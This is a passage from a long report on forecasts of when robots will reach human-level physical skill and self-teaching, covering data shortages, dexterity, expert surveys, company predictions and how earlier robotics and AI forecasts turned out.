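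Goldberg uses picking up a glass as an example. A robot has to judge exactly where the glass is, move its fingertips there and close them around it correctly. People do this without thinking, so they assume it is easier than playing Go.

This explanation helps show why people misjudge robots but is a poor guide to how long engineers will need. Vision is hundreds of millions of years older than writing, yet computers learned to label photographs well before they could write a decent essay. The order of progress better fits a simpler explanation, that computers improve fastest where recorded examples are plentiful or a program can easily check the result. The internet had billions of pictures and pages of text, and a chess program can play millions of games against itself. Physical skill has had neither advantage except where simulation works, as it does for walking. If this is right, Moravec's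 paradox is largely another result of the data gap and should weaken as companies record more physical activity.

Roboticists disagree about whether this is already happening. Potter quotes the writer Gwern's "scaling hypothesis", that intelligence comes from applying simple learning methods to varied experience on a very large scale. Zheng and colleagues' results are what one would expect if the hypothesis also holds for hands. Some of Goldberg's examples are already out of date. In September 2025, The Robot Report quoted him as saying that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. Ten months later, Google DeepMind reported that Apollo could usually unscrew a bulb and sometimes screw one in.

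That is real progress in less than a year, but the gap between physical skill and reasoning could still be growing. While Apollo was learning to change light bulbs, AI programs were learning to do about a week of software work. Robots are getting better at what Moravec said was hard, but more slowly than computers are getting better at everything else. A forecast that ends in 2031 depends on how quickly robots approach human skill, whether or not reasoning programs get further ahead.

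### Whether learning like a person needs new ideas

A person has been awake for about 117,000 hours by the age of 20, assuming 16 hours a day. Dyna Robotics trained its model on more than eight times as many hours, but the resulting robots can do far less than a 20-year-old. Some researchers conclude that the human brain learns by an undiscovered method, and that adding data to current methods will never produce it.

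The comparison isn't entirely fair to robots. A newborn has a brain and body shaped by evolution, which no robot training run includes. Children also choose what to try next and feel the result at once, whereas a model trained on video can only watch. It may be fairer to compare how much extra experience an adult and an already trained robot need to learn a new task. Robots have improved a great deal on that measure. Dyna Robotics says its model learned to twist open a bottle cap with five-fingered hands from 13 minutes of data.

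In another test, Zheng and colleagues trained their robot on new tasks using 100 human demonstrations and one robot demonstration of each. It scored 0.88 out of 1 on folding a shirt and 0.55 on unscrewing water bottles, where it had that many demonstrations for each of three bottles. But the researchers had first trained the model on 344 other tabletop tasks, with about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. Without that stage or the earlier training on human video, the robot failed. The new tasks also shared some basic movements with the old ones, whereas a person can often learn even a quite unfamiliar movement from one example.

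Continual learning is a separate problem, and most robots stop learning once they are installed. If engineers simply continue training a neural network on a new task, it often gets worse at old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A human kitchen assistant who is told once that a drawer sticks will remember it the next day without forgetting how to wash a pan.

Companies can work around some of this. A robot could save "the second drawer sticks" as a written note and read it before each job. Companies could also collect recordings from every robot during the day and retrain the shared model on old and new data together, which would limit forgetting. These methods might make robots useful enough that buyers wouldn't care whether they learned as people do. But a written note helps much less with a physical knack, such as exactly how hard to pull the drawer.

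Brooks thinks people often plan a whole movement and use touch to adjust the plan as they go, whereas a robot's policy usually reacts to its current sensor readings. If he is right, robots would have to learn both how to make such plans and how to adjust them by touch. Current systems already do some planning, but their results don't yet show that planning works for a task done mainly by feel.

Nobody can prove that physical skill requires an undiscovered idea, and people who said language required one were wrong about much of what computers could do. But a robot would show that it is becoming a faster learner by needing steadily less practice on new tasks that have little in common with its training data. A rising success rate on a fixed set of tasks doesn't show this.

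### Which arguments imply delay and which imply failure

The data gap implies that general-purpose robots will take longer to arrive, but Goldberg expects learning from data to produce them eventually. The delay could be short if training on video of humans keeps improving robots as it has so far, or much longer if robots need mostly real robot experience.

Problems with hands and batteries also mean delays and higher costs. The danger of falls could keep today's two-legged designs away from people altogether, but it wouldn't stop a wheeled robot with the same software. Moravec's paradox is a reason not to assume that robots will soon clear tables just because computers can do mathematics, though it doesn't by itself imply that anything is impossible.

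Brooks's argument about touch implies that one current method, learning from ordinary video alone, cannot produce human-level dexterity. The results so far suggest that he underestimated how much robots could do with cameras, but they don't refute his argument for tasks that depend on touch. If he is right about those tasks, adding touch sensors and collecting the data to use them would take extra years.

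According to the missing-ideas argument, current methods can't learn as people do, and neither more data nor better hands would fix that. This is mainly a reason to doubt that robots will soon learn any new task as fast as a person. Current methods might still be enough for a robot to match people at most existing jobs after long training on each one.

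## What experts, forecasters and company leaders now predict

People who follow AI and robotics closely expect human-level machines anywhere from the end of 2026 to the second half of the century. Some disagree about how fast the technology will improve. Others are predicting different events, such as software that can do any desk job, a robot that can load a dishwasher, or humanoids starting to sell in large numbers.

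### When experts expect AI to match people at desk work

The most systematic forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey the institute ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

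The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Survey respondents estimated how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and when that would happen if it did.

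The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. People often quote 2050 without saying that it assumes the event happens, which makes the experts sound more confident than they are. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), rising to 50% only in the late 2050s.

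This standard is demanding for desk work, since a program that beat top professionals in 99 of 100 occupations would still fail it. But it requires no physical work. A humanoid that met the standard and could also cook, repair and build as well as skilled people could not arrive before the software alone, so the panel's dates are probably too early for such a robot.

But the panel may be too pessimistic about software. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. In METR's November 2026 results, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which suggests that AI may already be close to what the panel forecast. This progress is a reason to give the 2050 date less weight, though it doesn't show that AI will soon master every desk job.

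Panelists have also raised their expectations slightly. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### How wording affected the answers about 2030

LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, although they are slower than most people and need consistent surroundings and occasional human guidance. In the rapid scenario, robots can help in any home or factory in the world. The scenarios describe what AI systems can do, whether or not many people use them.

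In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world. The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves about half for moderate progress. The paper originally presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, an error that titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

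The two questions can have quite different answers. Suppose an expert sees a 16% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel is then about 23% (0.16 × 90% + 0.84 × 10%). Another expert who is certain that progress won't be rapid could also answer 23%, if they expect that share of the panel to misjudge it.

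The best answer also depends on how the institute scores accuracy. It penalises the square of the error, so the first expert should give the average of the possible outcomes, 23%. If it penalised the size of the error, the same expert should answer 10%, the more likely outcome. Few people would work this out during a long survey, and titotal reports that one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected its description of the result, but nobody can tell which question each participant was answering.

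A commenter on titotal's post objects separately that even the slow scenario is very optimistic. People who read three ambitious scenarios may see the least ambitious one as the minimum, an effect called anchoring. The commenter notes that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots, thought a humanoid for household chores was about a decade away.

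One of the report's authors replied that participants only had to choose the closest scenario, so "slow" also covers anything slower. That gives pessimists an answer to choose, but it doesn't rule out anchoring. The institute could test for it by giving half the panel a version in which household robots improve very little.

The commenter puts the chance of even the slow scenario at well below 0.1%. That seems far too low, at least for the household robots. By 2026, robots could already do some chores in unfamiliar homes, and the scenario allows them to be slow and need occasional help. Reliability is the harder condition to meet, because the survey generally counted a capability only if the machine was about as reliable as a human professional.

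Wording can have an even larger effect on long-range forecasts. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about automating every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers don't have a settled view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, wording effects and bias in who takes part among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It suggests that asking the same people repeatedly, as LEAP does, can help separate real changes of opinion from noise.

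### Forecasts for household and low-cost robots

Metaculus combines the predictions of anyone who wants to take part. One of its questions asks whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. In July 2026, 112 forecasters gave this a 74% chance, up from 45% in October 2025.

That is a large increase in nine months, but the robot might be much less capable than a person. 1X's NEO already sells for $20,000, so the price needs to fall only slightly. The robot also has to learn tasks from video, which is different from doing them reliably. One reason forecasters give for the high probability is uncertainty about what would count.

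On another Metaculus question, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), the estimate in October 2025 was that 3.47 million humanoids would be sold for domestic tasks before 2031, based on only 23 forecasters. If companies sell 62,500 humanoids in 2026, the number City News Service expects China to ship, and every humanoid goes to a home, sales would have to grow about 2.4-fold every year through 2030 to reach that total. That is close to the recent growth rate, but few humanoids so far have gone to homes.

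The mid-2032 forecast for a reliable household robot is more informative because it is about what the robot can do. Meeting it would require a lot of progress in about six years. In an April 2026 report for Epoch AI on what autonomous robots could do, Rivière and Denain found that robots were delivering food in several cities, but that companies were not yet using robots commercially for most household and industrial tasks.

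Two older Metaculus questions are about general AI. The one on "weakly general" AI involves only tests that a computer program could take. The one on the "first general AI system" adds a physical test, in which a robot must follow instructions to assemble a detailed model car. The gap between the two forecasts may partly reflect the second question's harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, rather than the time robots need to catch up with software. A robot that passed the assembly test might still be unable to do ordinary housework.

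Metaculus also pays experienced forecasters to comment on employment, and they disagree about how soon robots will affect manual jobs. In *Laborers and Movers*, one describes humanoids as experimental because they are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy, and have poor perception and dexterity. Another expects them to have a real effect soon. A third points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a very large number of robots, however capable they were.

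### What company leaders and sceptics say

Musk has made the boldest predictions with specific dates. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year. According to TechCentral's *From care homes to production lines, the robots are coming*, he also said that Tesla's Optimus would be doing simple factory tasks by then, and that Tesla would probably be selling humanoids to the public by the end of 2027. He expects robots to outnumber people eventually.

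Musk also said that these humanoids would do more or less anything their owners asked, so his statements come close to the full claim, with a date of 2027. But Tesla's first customers are also due in 2027, and they are to use the robots for industrial work. Selling robots to the public by the end of that year would leave Tesla little time to learn from those first customers.

Other company leaders at Davos were more cautious about robots in homes. The World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026) reports that experts thought the hardest technical breakthroughs were complete but that household robots would need further advances. That division is strange, because coping with unfamiliar homes is one of the hardest things a robot has to do.

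CNA's *When will humanoid robots go mainstream?* reports that Chinese company leaders at the Boao Forum in March 2026 gave estimates from two years to a decade for humanoid robots' "ChatGPT moment", meaning a breakthrough to mass adoption. Wang Xiaogang, chairman of Daxiao Robotics, said it could come in as little as two years if companies collected much more data and made good use of simulation and world models. Shao Hao of the phone maker Vivo's robotics lab said it would take closer to a decade, because large amounts of affordable training data are hard to get. Shen Dou, an executive at Baidu, said robot bodies still lacked stability, durability and dexterity.

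Some people who build humanoids also stress how hard the work is. Telegraf.news' *Заменят ли роботы-гуманоиды людей на заводах в 2026 году?* quotes Brett Adcock, head of Figure, as saying the number of joints and the way the body moves make humanoids extremely difficult to build. Alberto Rodriguez, who works on the Atlas humanoid at Boston Dynamics, calls reliability the biggest problem and asks what use a robot is if it can't keep up with people.

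Modar Alaoui, organiser of the Humanoids Summit in California, expects humanoids or other robots with AI to become normal but says it will take quite a while, according to 24 Chasa's *Учени*. At the same event, Cosima du Pasquier, co-founder of Haptica Robotics, said that many serious scientific problems remained.

Rodney Brooks is more pessimistic. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he predicts that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". A laboratory hand that briefly matched a human hand would not prove him wrong, because the prediction is about deployable dexterity. He also repeats his warning about the safety of walking humanoids. He plans to check these predictions every January until 2036.

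Benjie Holson, who set the household challenges for humanoids, thinks home robots are at least six years away. He is less pessimistic than Brooks, but even his earliest date is around 2031 or later.

Many of these people have money at stake. According to State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, investors put about $3 billion into humanoids in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024, and one funding round valued Figure at $39 billion. Musk, Adcock and Wang run companies that benefit when investors expect humanoids to improve quickly. Some sceptics have interests too. Brooks's company sells wheeled robots, and du Pasquier's develops touch sensing for robots, so she would gain if companies decided cameras were not enough.

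Adcock's and Rodriguez's warnings about difficulties are more persuasive than predictions of rapid success would be, because the warnings go against their interests. But a company may also say the work is hard because this helps explain its delays or makes its achievements look more impressive.

### What sales forecasts imply about ability

Analysts disagree widely about how many humanoids companies will sell. Interact Analysis, a market research firm, expects humanoids to reach a commercial turning point in 2032 and shipments to exceed 700,000 in 2035, generating about $15 billion in revenue (Controls, Drives & Automation, *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035*, 2026). Another firm, Berg Insight, expects annual shipments to grow from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040, when revenue would be $554 billion, according to I-Connect007. If shipments grew at a steady rate, they would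 reach about 2 million in 2035, nearly three times Interact's figure. Both forecasts imply an average price of about $21,000 per robot, so the firms disagree mainly about demand.

Berg's starting point already looks out of date, because China alone probably shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Forecasts can also change a lot from one edition to the next. TechCentral calculates that Grand View Research's latest report implies a market of about $15.3 billion in 2030, nearly four times the figure in its previous edition. Grand View previously expected most humanoids to have wheels and their largest use to be personal assistance and care. It now expects mostly two-legged robots, with manufacturing as the largest use, so the two editions describe rather different products.

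Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, while acknowledging technical, regulatory and economic obstacles that no forecast can fully model. Telegraf.news reports that Morgan Stanley expects total US sales to stay below 1 million through the end of the decade, and annual sales to pass 1 million only after 2036.

These figures are indirect evidence of what analysts expect robots to be able to do. Denain and Rivière argue that a robot able to do most manual work far more cheaply than a person would face almost unlimited demand. If such a robot existed by 2031, factories could probably build more than 700,000 a year by 2035. Interact's forecast of 700,000 shipments in 2035 therefore suggests that it expects robots in the early 2030s to be useful for only some jobs, or too expensive for most buyers.

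Market researchers sell these reports to companies in the industry, and investment banks can earn fees when robot makers raise money. Neither has an obvious reason to predict slow growth, so Interact's fairly modest forecast is more interesting, but it depends on assumptions about prices and demand as well as the robots' abilities.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

The table shows how much the forecast events differ. "Physical work" means the event requires a robot to do something in the physical world.

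| Who | When | Event | Physical work | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | No | Possibly by the end of 2026 |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so |
| LEAP superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Same as above | No | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if so |
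| LEAP experts, Murphy and colleagues | Summer 2025 | Panel judges progress by 2030 to be rapid, including robots that can help in any home or factory | Yes | 23% of the panel expected to choose it |
| 112 forecasters, Metaculus | July 2026 | Robot under $20,000 that learns new tasks from video, before 2030 | Yes | 74% |
| Metaculus forecasters, quoted in a comment on titotal's post | Late 2025 | Reliable and general household robot | Yes | Median mid-2032 |
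| Jonas, quoted in the same comment | 2025 | General-purpose humanoid for household chores | Yes | About 2035 |
| Musk, TechCentral | January 2026 | Tesla sells humanoids to the public | Yes | Probably by the end of 2027 |
| Wang Xiaogang, CNA | March 2026 | Breakthrough to mass adoption of humanoids | Yes | As little as two years |
| Shao Hao, CNA | March 2026 | Same as above | Yes | Closer to a decade |
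| Brooks | Forecast runs to January 2036 | Dexterity of deployable robots stays far below that of human hands | Yes | Expected |

Some of these forecasts could be true at the same time. Tesla could sell humanoids to the public in 2027 and a cheap robot could learn from video by 2029, even if no reliable household robot is available until 2035. Brooks could also be right about hands even if millions of people buy robots with simple grippers, since Physical Intelligence has shown that two fingers are enough for many chores.

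Musk's and the panel's forecasts about desk work are harder to reconcile. By "smarter than any human", Musk could mean better at solving difficult problems, and a program that achieved this might still fail LEAP's test because it was bad at a few occupations or too expensive. But if he means that AI will be better than people at almost all intellectual work, his forecast is decades earlier than the panel's. Murphy and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025 between most of the panel's forecasts and AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. There is reason to doubt both sides, because Musk has a financial interest in rapid progress and the panel seems to have underestimated recent progress in software.

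The forecasts for household robots agree more closely when mass adoption is treated separately from reliability. The Metaculus forecasters, Jonas and Holson all give dates around or after the end of 2031. Wang's forecast of two years is much earlier, but it was about adoption, and people might buy many robots that still need remote operators.

None of these forecasts directly covers when robots will match skilled people at nearly all physical work, but the household forecasts limit how soon anyone who accepts them should expect it. If there is a 50% chance of a reliable household robot by mid-2032, there must be a lower chance that, by the end of 2031, a robot will also be able to repair cars, fit pipes and care for patients as well as skilled workers do. Brooks's prediction rules this out entirely because such work requires good hands, so he and Musk really do disagree under this definition.

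The forecasts cover self-teaching even less. The Metaculus question about learning from video comes closest, but it doesn't limit how much people can help with the training. None of the forecasts estimates when a robot will learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person. The probabilities therefore don't directly support or refute the claim that robots will teach themselves to a human level by 2031.

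## How earlier forecasts fared and why they missed in both directions

Many older forecasts about robots and AI can now be checked because their dates have passed. Forecasters have often been too early in predicting when robots would do physical work. In recent years, they have more often underestimated progress in AI software.

### Robots that did not arrive on time

In the 1950s, experts were so impressed by how fast computers could calculate that they expected robots to be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Scientific American* essay *Rise of the Robots*. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, went further in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". No machine was close to that in 1985, and none can do it now.

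Moravec, writing around 2008, thought the early forecasters had far too little computing power. He estimated how much a robot would need by comparing the retina with computer vision programs. The retina's processing layer weighs about 0.02 grams and does work that would take a computer about 1,000 million instructions per second. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier, so he put its power at roughly 100 million million instructions per second. He then described four generations of robots, each with the computing power of a more advanced animal:

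| Generation | Comparable animal | Million instructions per second | Main ability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 20,000 | Follows programs for almost any simple chore | 2010 |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | Learns from rewards and mistakes | Not given |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | Rehearses tasks in simulation | Not given |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | Reasons and generalises | 2040 |

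He wrote that "by 2010 we will see mobile robots as big as people", able to vacuum, dust and take out the rubbish. He made that forecast only about two years before its deadline, and it failed. The abilities he expected later arrived out of order. Robots now learn by trial and error and rehearse in simulation, and reasoning programs direct some of them, but none can reliably do almost every simple chore.

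The computing power came sooner than Moravec expected. In 2017 a single Nvidia chip, the V100, could already do more than 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations per second, although these aren't quite the same as the instructions he counted. His 2040 forecast for human-level robots could still come true. But he also said it would count against his reasoning if robots still lacked some skills once their computers matched the brain. Dexterity currently looks like one of those skills, though the shortage of training data could also explain why robots lack it.

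Elon Musk's dates for Tesla's Optimus humanoid have slipped too. In July 2024 he wrote on X that Tesla would have "genuinely useful" humanoids in low production for its own use in 2025 and, hopefully, in high production for other companies in 2026. By October 2026 Tesla had only started early production, and it expected to ship the first robots to customers in 2027. His 2025 prediction is harder to judge because Tesla has published little about what the robots did in its factories.

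### The self-driving precedent

Navlab V, an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University, crossed the United States in October 1995, driving itself more than 95% of the time. Moravec cites this trip and two later contests run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as reasons for optimism. Several driverless cars finished a 132-mile desert course in the 2005 contest, and several drove for half a day in urban traffic conditions in the 2007 contest.

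Google began testing self-driving cars in 2009. In October 2016, Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but Tesla did not demonstrate such a trip by then. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, with safety drivers still in the cars. In October 2020, it began offering the public there rides without safety drivers, 11 years after Google's first tests and 25 years after Navlab's trip.

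Waymo's cars still depend on people. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks describes three groups of human helpers: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who tell a car what to do when its software can't decide, and gig workers who deal with problems such as a door left open. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed this dependence. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that, according to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but some sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked streets.

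Waymo served five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. In May 2026 it cut back its freeway driving after several safety incidents. The commercial service took decades to develop and still needs people for some of the work. A household robot could follow a similar path, and remote staff might still be telling it which cupboard to open long after customers start paying for it.

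The comparison with household robots is imperfect. A driver controls little more than the steering, accelerator and brakes, whereas a robot hand may have 20 joints. But a driving mistake can kill someone, so a car has to be extremely reliable before the safety driver can leave, while a robot that folds a towel badly can try again. Robot makers can also start from models pretrained on text, images and video, which Google didn't have in 2009.

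### Progress that came sooner than expected

Robots completed most of Benjie Holson's household challenges in about three months, much sooner than he expected when he set them.

The State of AI Report wrongly predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find products customers wanted. Investment roughly doubled in 2025. The report explains that investors were paying for the chance that AI models would turn robots into a general-purpose platform, whether or not current robots sold well. It may still be right that current products are weak. It now recommends that robotics forecasts specify whether they predict technical ability, repeat orders, costs or funding.

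Forecasts of AI software have missed by more. In late 2025, the median expert on LEAP's panel expected the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that this was only 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved 3 of the problems between them. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 58%, so the forecast was clearly too low, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

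A larger test was a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted progress in AI, climate technology and other fields. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

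Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error about physical technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost much more than they expected. Humanoid robots combine software with hardware that companies must build, test and repair, so forecasters could underestimate progress in a robot's software while overestimating progress in its hardware.

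Forecasters can do well when they have good trends to follow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for a difficult mathematics test was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

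### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey in the AI Impacts series, which covered 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. Researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Three of these involved physical robots, and between 28 and 35 researchers answered each of those three questions. Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and the writer Scott Alexander compares the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

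| Milestone | Even chance, 2016 survey | Even chance, 2022 survey | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Early 2022 (5.6 years) | 2027 | Robots fold clothes, but no published test described here shows one matching an employee's speed |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with general-purpose hardware | Late 2024 (8.4 years) | 2027 | Apparently not achieved |
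| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets on two legs | Early 2028 (11.8 years) | 2032 | Very probably within reach since April 2026 |

No robot has raced the best human runners over exactly 5 kilometres, but the Beijing half marathon provides strong evidence that one could beat them. At the 2026 winner's average pace, a robot would finish 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance. The researchers were therefore too optimistic about laundry and LEGO, and about two years too pessimistic about running. This fits other evidence that simulation helps robots much more with walking and running than with handling objects.

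Expected dates for the handling tasks kept moving. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 16 researchers gave the laundry task a median 55% chance of being achieved within ten years, and 22 gave the LEGO task 58%. Those figures put the even-chance date for both at around 2028 or 2029. In 2022 the even-chance date was 2027, only slightly fewer years away than it had been in 2016.

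For all 32 milestones, the original researchers did reasonably well. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* judges that they expected about 9 to be achieved by February 2023, and that 10 had been. The review gives them a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

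Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything to take two-thirds as long.

A score of 0.21 is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 milestones would be reached could have matched it by giving each one a 31% chance. Choosing 31% would have required hindsight, and the review's method of rounding probabilities down counted against the researchers. Still, the researchers were better at estimating how much would happen than at identifying which milestones would come first. Rethink Priorities found that writing and coding had progressed faster than the researchers expected,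 and robotics and game playing more slowly.

The 2022 survey's forecasts were much less accurate. By the time Alexander checked, nine milestones had been reached, all before the new median dates. Some had been reached before the survey began. For example, a program had beaten top poker professionals in 2019, yet the median answer was that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

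Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and give roughly the same number whenever someone asks. If the standard answer is "about six years", it will sometimes be right by luck. In the six years between the two surveys, the median date moved about three years later, whereas giving the same number of years each time would have moved it by six.

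### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel on 1 January 2018, and he has graded them every year since. Many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic. In 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up well but that "overall I was a little too optimistic".

Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would operate in fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He already counts that as correct because Waymo would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He also predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He says nobody has yet shown a robot that can do even one of these tasks repeatedly.

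Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which makes them easier to get right. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for everything would probably have a near-perfect record so far. The scorecard is therefore good evidence that Brooks was not too pessimistic about most of these technologies, but weaker evidence that he can predict when they will arrive. His predictions that something will happen "by" a certain year test whether he was too optimistic. He expected frequent suborbital tourist flights by 2026, but both companies that offered them have paused their flights.

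Brooks also uses judgment when he grades his predictions. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked. A passenger in San Francisco could reasonably say that Waymo does this now. Brooks lists Waymo as the first example in a separate category, for achievements that look like what he said would take longer but still rely on hidden human help. That distinction is fair in a report about self-teaching machines, but a stricter judge might mark the prediction as too pessimistic.

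Brooks thinks many forecasters go wrong by confusing four speeds: how fast researchers have new ideas, how fast hype spreads, how fast companies deploy a technology widely, and how fast it changes the whole economy. Language models illustrate the gap between the first two. Google researchers published the key paper in June 2017, but most people did not recognise these models as the next major advance in AI until 2023.

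Hype about humanoids has grown much faster than deployment. Figure's valuation rose fifteenfold in nineteen months, while Agility Robotics' sales remained tiny. A robot company's valuation is poor evidence of when its robots will be able to clean a kitchen, although hype can speed up progress by bringing in more money for research.

### Winfield's forecast for 2029

In March 2014, the roboticist Alan Winfield published *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* on Robohub, in reply to a prediction by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that had made headlines that year. Winfield's forecast has three years left, so it is too early to judge.

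He wrote that human intelligence combines several abilities, including logic, emotion and an understanding of other people. He argued that engineers would have to design a robot's body and mind together, and that they had barely begun to understand how a baby develops into a capable adult. He said that more computing power would not be enough, just as a pile of marble is not enough to build a cathedral, and that researchers would need new theories and engineering methods.

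Some of Winfield's reasons look weaker now. Language models can apply what they have learned to a wide range of intellectual problems, and researchers built them largely by training networks on more data with more computing power. His argument is stronger for robots that must learn unfamiliar physical work as quickly as people do. His forecast for 2029 could still be right even if some of his reasons were wrong.

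### Why forecasters go wrong

People often mistake a demonstration for general competence. In 1995, Navlab V could follow roads across most of a continent, but it could not have worked as a city taxi. In the thousand-task experiment at Imperial College London, the robot's success rate was about ten percentage points lower on tasks with new objects, and new rooms, lighting and instructions would probably lower it further.

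Even a competent machine may not be reliable enough to sell. Moravec describes mobile robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in corners or fell down stairs. Customers rejected them, but would forgive a fault that came after six months. If a robot fails at random, once every 30 days on average, it has only about a 0.25% chance of lasting 180 days. To have an even chance, it would need to average about 260 days between failures. Forecasters can also overestimate the gap between a demonstration and a product. In Epoch AI's survey, they predicted most test scores fairly well, but AI revenue grew far faster than they expected.

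Incentives probably matter too. Like Musk, Moravec had a commercial interest, as chief scientist of Seegrid, which sold mobile robots. Winfield suggested a more personal motive for Kurzweil, who would like to live long enough to see his prediction come true. But 82% of the respondents to the 2016 survey worked in academia, and they were also too optimistic about laundry. None of the studies described here separates incentives from ordinary optimism. Comparing forecasts from equally knowledgeable people with and without shares in robot companies could help do so.

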